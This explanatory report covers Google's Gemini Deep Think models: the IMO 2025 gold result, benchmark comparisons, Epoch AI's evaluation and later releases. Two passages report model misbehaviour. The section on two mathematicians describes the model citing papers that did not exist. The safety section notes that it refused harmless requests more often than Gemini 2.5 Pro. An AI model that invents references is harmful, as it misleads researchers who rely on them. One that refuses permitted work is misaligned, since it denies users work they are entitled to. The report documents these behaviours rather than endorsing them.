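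Problem 3 was the hardest of the five problems that Epoch AI considered routine, and its solution shows why. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every function f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). Trying prime numbers leads to two cases: either f(n) = n for all n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime r divides some f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and hence r, divides r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2. Setting b = 3 shows that f(n) also divides 3^n − 1, which no power of 2 above 4n does, so f(n) ≤ 4n. The smallest c is 4 because one such function has f(4) = 16.

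Most steps come from substituting a natural value, and both companies' models took this approach with minor variations. Chen wrote a full solution within about an hour of waking up, though he normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in four and a half hours. He also reports that 45 contestants tied at 35 points.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the model had to write five proofs without a logical gap and had one submission for each. This concession is bigger than it may appear, because a model that solves each such problem seven times out of ten would get all five right on only about one exam in six. The May preview had earned about half the points on the USAMO, and a model that solves one problem rated 30 may still fail some rated 25 or less.

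IMO-ProofBench, published after Epoch AI's essay, gives a broader measure. The IMO-gold model scored 65.7% on the full advanced set, compared with 37.6% for the August version and 23.3% for the best model from another company. The large gain was specific to writing proofs, and the model's lead was much smaller on a companion test of 400 short-answer problems, where it scored 80.0% and Grok 4 scored 73.1%.

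Part of Epoch AI's argument is still consistent with this evidence. An IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, so a model that solved all but the hard ones would score 66.7%. The IMO-gold model's 61.1% on the new problems is compatible with that pattern, though the paper gives no breakdown by difficulty. On the altered 2024 IMO, the model scored 76.2%, or 32 points. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned 28 points, the equivalent of four complete solutions, on the original, but those problems had been public for a year by the time the IMO-gold model was tested.

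### Gold from the ordinary model

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) gave a further reason to doubt that the gold medal required a new model. It reported that plain Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems if it repeatedly checked and corrected its work. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved five. MathArena had earlier tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this exam using the best of 32 solutions, and it scored only 31.6%.

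The model first drafts a proof, which usually uses up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens (the small units of text it generates while reasoning). A second request to review and improve the draft gives it another 32,768. The model then acts as a verifier and lists the problems in the proof, separating critical errors from gaps in justification. An optional step removes false alarms from the list. The model revises the proof and verifies it again, repeating the cycle until the proof passes five checks or the run fails. Several independent runs may be necessary.

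The first version of the experiment included hints. Commenters under the coordinator's post mention suggestions to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. The general prompts in the October revision contain no such suggestions. Epoch AI cautioned in August that nobody had independently verified the result, but MathArena later tested the procedure on a university competition held after its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% without the procedure and 94.5% with it, which ranked third among 434 human participants.

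On IMO-ProofBench the same procedure helped much less. Luong and colleagues ran it up to 100 times in parallel for each problem. The procedure raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 33.3% to 52.4% on the USAMO, but only from 15.9% to 17.5% on the new problems, a gain of two points out of 126. Google had an interest in this comparison, though the comparison used Huang and Yang's published code.

The most likely explanation is that checking can complete a nearly correct proof but seldom supplies a missing idea. Five of the 2025 IMO problems needed few unusual ideas, so the checking loop was enough for gold. That supports Epoch AI's view of the exam. But the IMO-gold model scored more than 40 percentage points higher than the other system on the new problems, so it was considerably better than their equal IMO scores could show.

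Stronger models and better procedures soon removed that advantage. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a procedure for off-the-shelf models. Its best run beat the IMO-gold model on the advanced set, where human experts graded the proofs. By March 2026, Google's Aletheia system had reached 91.9% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 76.7%, according to scores collected in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The benchmark's problems were public by then, so contamination is a greater risk for these scores.

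The 2026 IMO distinguished better between strong models. In tests described in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while four other models did not solve Problem 3 in any of eighteen runs.

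## The August 2025 release to Google AI Ultra subscribers

On 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing the gold medal, Google added Deep Think to the Gemini app. Only subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan at $250 a month, could use it. Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet* reported that subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day, but that Google would not say how many.

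Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, first described the released model as the one "that won the IMO Gold Medal". He soon posted a correction. Subscribers were getting "a variation of our IMO gold model that is faster", while the full model went to a set of mathematicians. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied both posts on his blog.

Google wrote that the IMO-gold model takes hours to reason about a complex problem, but on its current help page for Deep Think it tells subscribers to expect an answer in a few minutes. The August version may still have shared much of its training with the IMO-gold model, since Google described the training of both in almost the same words. Shorter thinking time could therefore account for much of the gap between them, though Google has not said so.

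### The model card's scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares the August version's scores with those of three other models on four benchmarks. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

| Benchmark | August version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8% | 21.6% | 20.3% | 25.4% |
| IMO 2025 | 60.7% | 31.6% | 16.7% | 21.4% |
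| AIME 2025 | 99.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 79.0% |

Google did not publish a USAMO score with the August release, although its headline score in May was on that exam. The August version's USAMO score of 52.4% appeared only in Google's later benchmark paper. LiveCodeBench is the only test for which Google published scores at both I/O and the August release.

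LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests. A model reads a problem with a few example inputs and outputs, then writes a program (Jain, Han and colleagues, *LiveCodeBench*, 2024). The program must pass all of the problem's tests, which the model has not seen and which numbered about 17 per problem in the original version. The score is the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1).

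Every problem is labelled with its contest date, so testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training data ended. Google used problems from 1 January to 1 May 2025. The August version's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so its main training data should contain few of these problems, though later training could have included some.

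On these problems the August version failed 12.4% of the time, less than half as often as plain Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May preview failed 19.6% of the time (a score of 80.4%). In a footnote to the table, Google warns that it updates its benchmarks and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. The May score did not come from a model card, but the same caution applies unless both tests used the same problems.

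The AIME score is nearly perfect. It corresponds to 119 correct answers out of 120, which would mean one mistake in four runs through the thirty problems. Google's figures for the other three models are all within one percentage point of those in *MathArena*, so this row at least agrees with outside tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from dozens of subjects, were much further from the maximum, and the August version led Grok 4 by 9.4 points.

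Google says that it compared only models without extra tools, but also that it took all the Gemini scores from the app, where Deep Think automatically runs code and searches the web. It does not explain how it switched the tools off.

### What the bronze medal means

The August version's score of 60.7% on the 2025 IMO is 25.5 points out of 42. According to IMO's *Results*, contestants that year needed 19 points for bronze, 28 for silver and 35 for gold, so the model scored in the bronze range, as did 145 of the 630 contestants. The half point means the score is an average over repeated trials. If the model earned nothing on Problem 6, which none of the gold-level AI models solved, it averaged 5.1 points out of 7 on the other five.

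The IMO confirmed the gold medal but not this result. Google says the result comes from "internal evaluations" and did not publish the proofs or the marks for each problem.

The other scores in the row come from MathArena's best-of-32 test, which gives a model a better chance than a single attempt. Each model compared its own 32 proofs of a problem, two at a time, until one remained for the human judges to mark. MathArena repeated the procedure four times and averaged the marks. One pass through the exam cost about $108 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

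Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had tested this kind of selection on proofs by o4-mini in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Comparing proofs in pairs worked better than having the model score each proof separately. Pairwise comparison was still improving at eight drafts, while separate scoring stopped improving at about five. The method is imperfect because most of the models they tested judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 92% of o3's.

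Selection still made a big difference at the IMO. One of MathArena's judges looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. That was a quick impression, but it suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6% depended heavily on choosing from 32 drafts.

The comparison favours the rivals in number of attempts. Google was also fair to Grok 4 in using the 9 points it earned with a custom prompt rather than the 5 that *MathArena* lists. But a single attempt by Deep Think may already involve choosing among many internal drafts. If there are dozens of drafts, best-of-32 is the closer match.

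The grading is also uncertain. If Google's graders overscored the answers by as much as Gemini 3 Pro did in the autograder tests by Ospanov and colleagues, the August version's real score would be about 8 points lower, at 17.5. That would still be higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3 and the 16 that GPT-5 scored in MathArena's test soon afterwards, but too low for a bronze medal.

### Epoch AI's tests

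Epoch AI ran the most thorough outside evaluation of the August version. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept control over publication. There was no public API, so four evaluators entered the problems by hand in the app, where the model could use code and search tools.

Epoch AI began with FrontierMath, its own benchmark of 350 problems, which range from advanced undergraduate work to research. All but twelve are private, and each has a short answer that a computer can check. Deep Think solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% of Tier 4, the hardest, both records at the time. The evaluators gave credit for nine correct answers in the wrong format. Without those, the scores would have been about 26% and 8%. Deep Think gave no response to nine problems after ten tries.

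The people who wrote the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one required. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge (correlation −0.22) or precision (−0.24), while the link with creativity was weaker (−0.09). Epoch AI concluded that the new record came mainly from better knowledge and more accurate calculation. The correlations were small, so they support this explanation only modestly.

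On one public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes got the right answer by working out small cases and guessing a general formula. Models had lost marks on the USAMO for guessing in this way.

Deep Think had more trouble with proofs. The evaluators gave it two problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it never solved either. Both problems were online before its knowledge cutoff, so the failures are more informative than successes would have been, since those might have come from recall.

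In the first problem, a snail named Turbo tries to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo returns to the top whenever he meets a monster, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

The answer is three. Turbo uses the first attempt to walk along the second row until he finds its monster. If it is not at the edge of the board, the rest of that column is safe, and Turbo can reach it from the third row by going round the monster on either side. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of these routes is blocked, and he needs at most two more attempts. If the monster is at the edge, he takes a zigzag path and either gets across or finds another monster he can go round. Two attempts are not enough, because he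 might meet a monster in the first cell he enters in row two and again in row three.

In four of its ten attempts, Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, but its reasoning was completely wrong. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns, then argued that some third route had to work without saying which. It would have scored 40% on a short-answer test. In another four attempts, it answered 2,022.

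The second problem is about functions f on the rational numbers for which, for every x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for one such function. The correct answer is two. In nine of its ten attempts, Deep Think gave the answer as one, claiming that the sum is always zero. A counterexample is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, because the sum is then 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. In the remaining attempt, Deep Think found a function for which the sum takes two values but could not prove that no function gives more.

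Only 1% of the human contestants earned full marks on this problem, so Deep Think's failure to solve it is understandable. But Google's AlphaProof had solved it in 2024, so training on data from AlphaProof evidently did not give Deep Think all of that system's abilities.

Epoch AI saw a more promising sign in geometry. An AIME problem asks where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets its 60° rotation about the origin. Other models find the equation of the rotated parabola, which leads to a fourth-degree equation. A simpler method uses the fact that the two curves are mirror images in the line y = −√3x. The required point lies on that line, so substitution gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0. Deep Think's method was closer to this one and used the fact that rotation about the origin preserves a point's distance from it. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Deep Think on data from AlphaGeometry, which works with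 geometric relationships rather than coordinates, but Google has not confirmed this.

The evaluators also found that Deep Think got a school problem wrong. The task was to find how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed for 80 stones of 75 pounds each. Deep Think answered three, which is the total weight divided by 2,000. But each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks can carry 78 and a fourth is needed.

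### Two mathematicians and the false citations

Epoch AI also paid two mathematicians to try the model on their own work. Both found it helpful and roughly comparable to the best models then available.

Paata Ivanisvili gave Deep Think eight problems from his research. It summarised one of his technical papers well and found the main obstacle in a problem that mathematicians had only recently solved. In six of the eight cases, though, it cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the results it claimed. One citation was to a supposed counterexample by two of Ivanisvili's collaborators. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand, and found GPT-5 Pro's references much more reliable.

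Dan Romik had a better experience. When he asked Deep Think to look for errors in his graduate textbook, it found a real logical error, though many of its reports were false alarms, apparently because it had misread the PDF. Its references seemed accurate, and one was to a recent paper he had not known about. It solved the first of two research-level problems he had devised but failed the second, which needed more original thinking and which the older o3-mini had once solved. In his view, it "lacks the originality and deep reasoning capabilities of a good human mathematician".

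Results from two people who asked different questions can't establish how often the citations are wrong. But Ivanisvili's result is similar to the invented references that MathArena's judges had found in Gemini 2.5 Pro's USAMO proofs that spring, so the problem persisted despite more thinking time and a search tool.

### Safety findings

According to the model card, Deep Think reached an early warning alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in the safety tests that had delayed the release. This was the one significant finding it reports from those tests. Google's safety framework sets the alert threshold below the critical level, at which a model could give a poorly resourced group substantially more ability to cause mass casualties.

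The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who estimated that Deep Think helped substantially more than web searches with some steps of an attack. It did not consistently help with every critical step, and some of its answers contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level itself, so it added measures to block dangerous answers, monitor for misuse and penalize abusive accounts. The experts had tested the model without these protections.

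Google wrote that a final assessment needed further study. In mid-2026 its list of model cards still showed that the card was last updated on 1 August 2025, so Google had not added a final assessment to it by then. Ordinary users were more likely to notice that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

### Later versions

In September 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think attempted the problems set at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main programming contest for university teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five-hour limit, including one that no team solved. That would have placed it second among 139 teams. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution and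 tested it, then improved their programs using the results of all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed the solutions but, like the IMO, did not examine the system behind them. Subscribers again did not get the model that achieved the result, since Lin and Cheng call the one in the app a "lightweight version".

On 4 December 2025, Google replaced the app version with Gemini 3 Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reports that it scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 34.8% in August. Using code, it also scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles.

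An upgrade in early 2026 raised these scores to 48.4% and 84.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering tasks*. With the upgrade, Google also let researchers apply for early access to Deep Think through an API. In November 2026, subscribers gained access to Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model. By then, the Ultra plan started at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.
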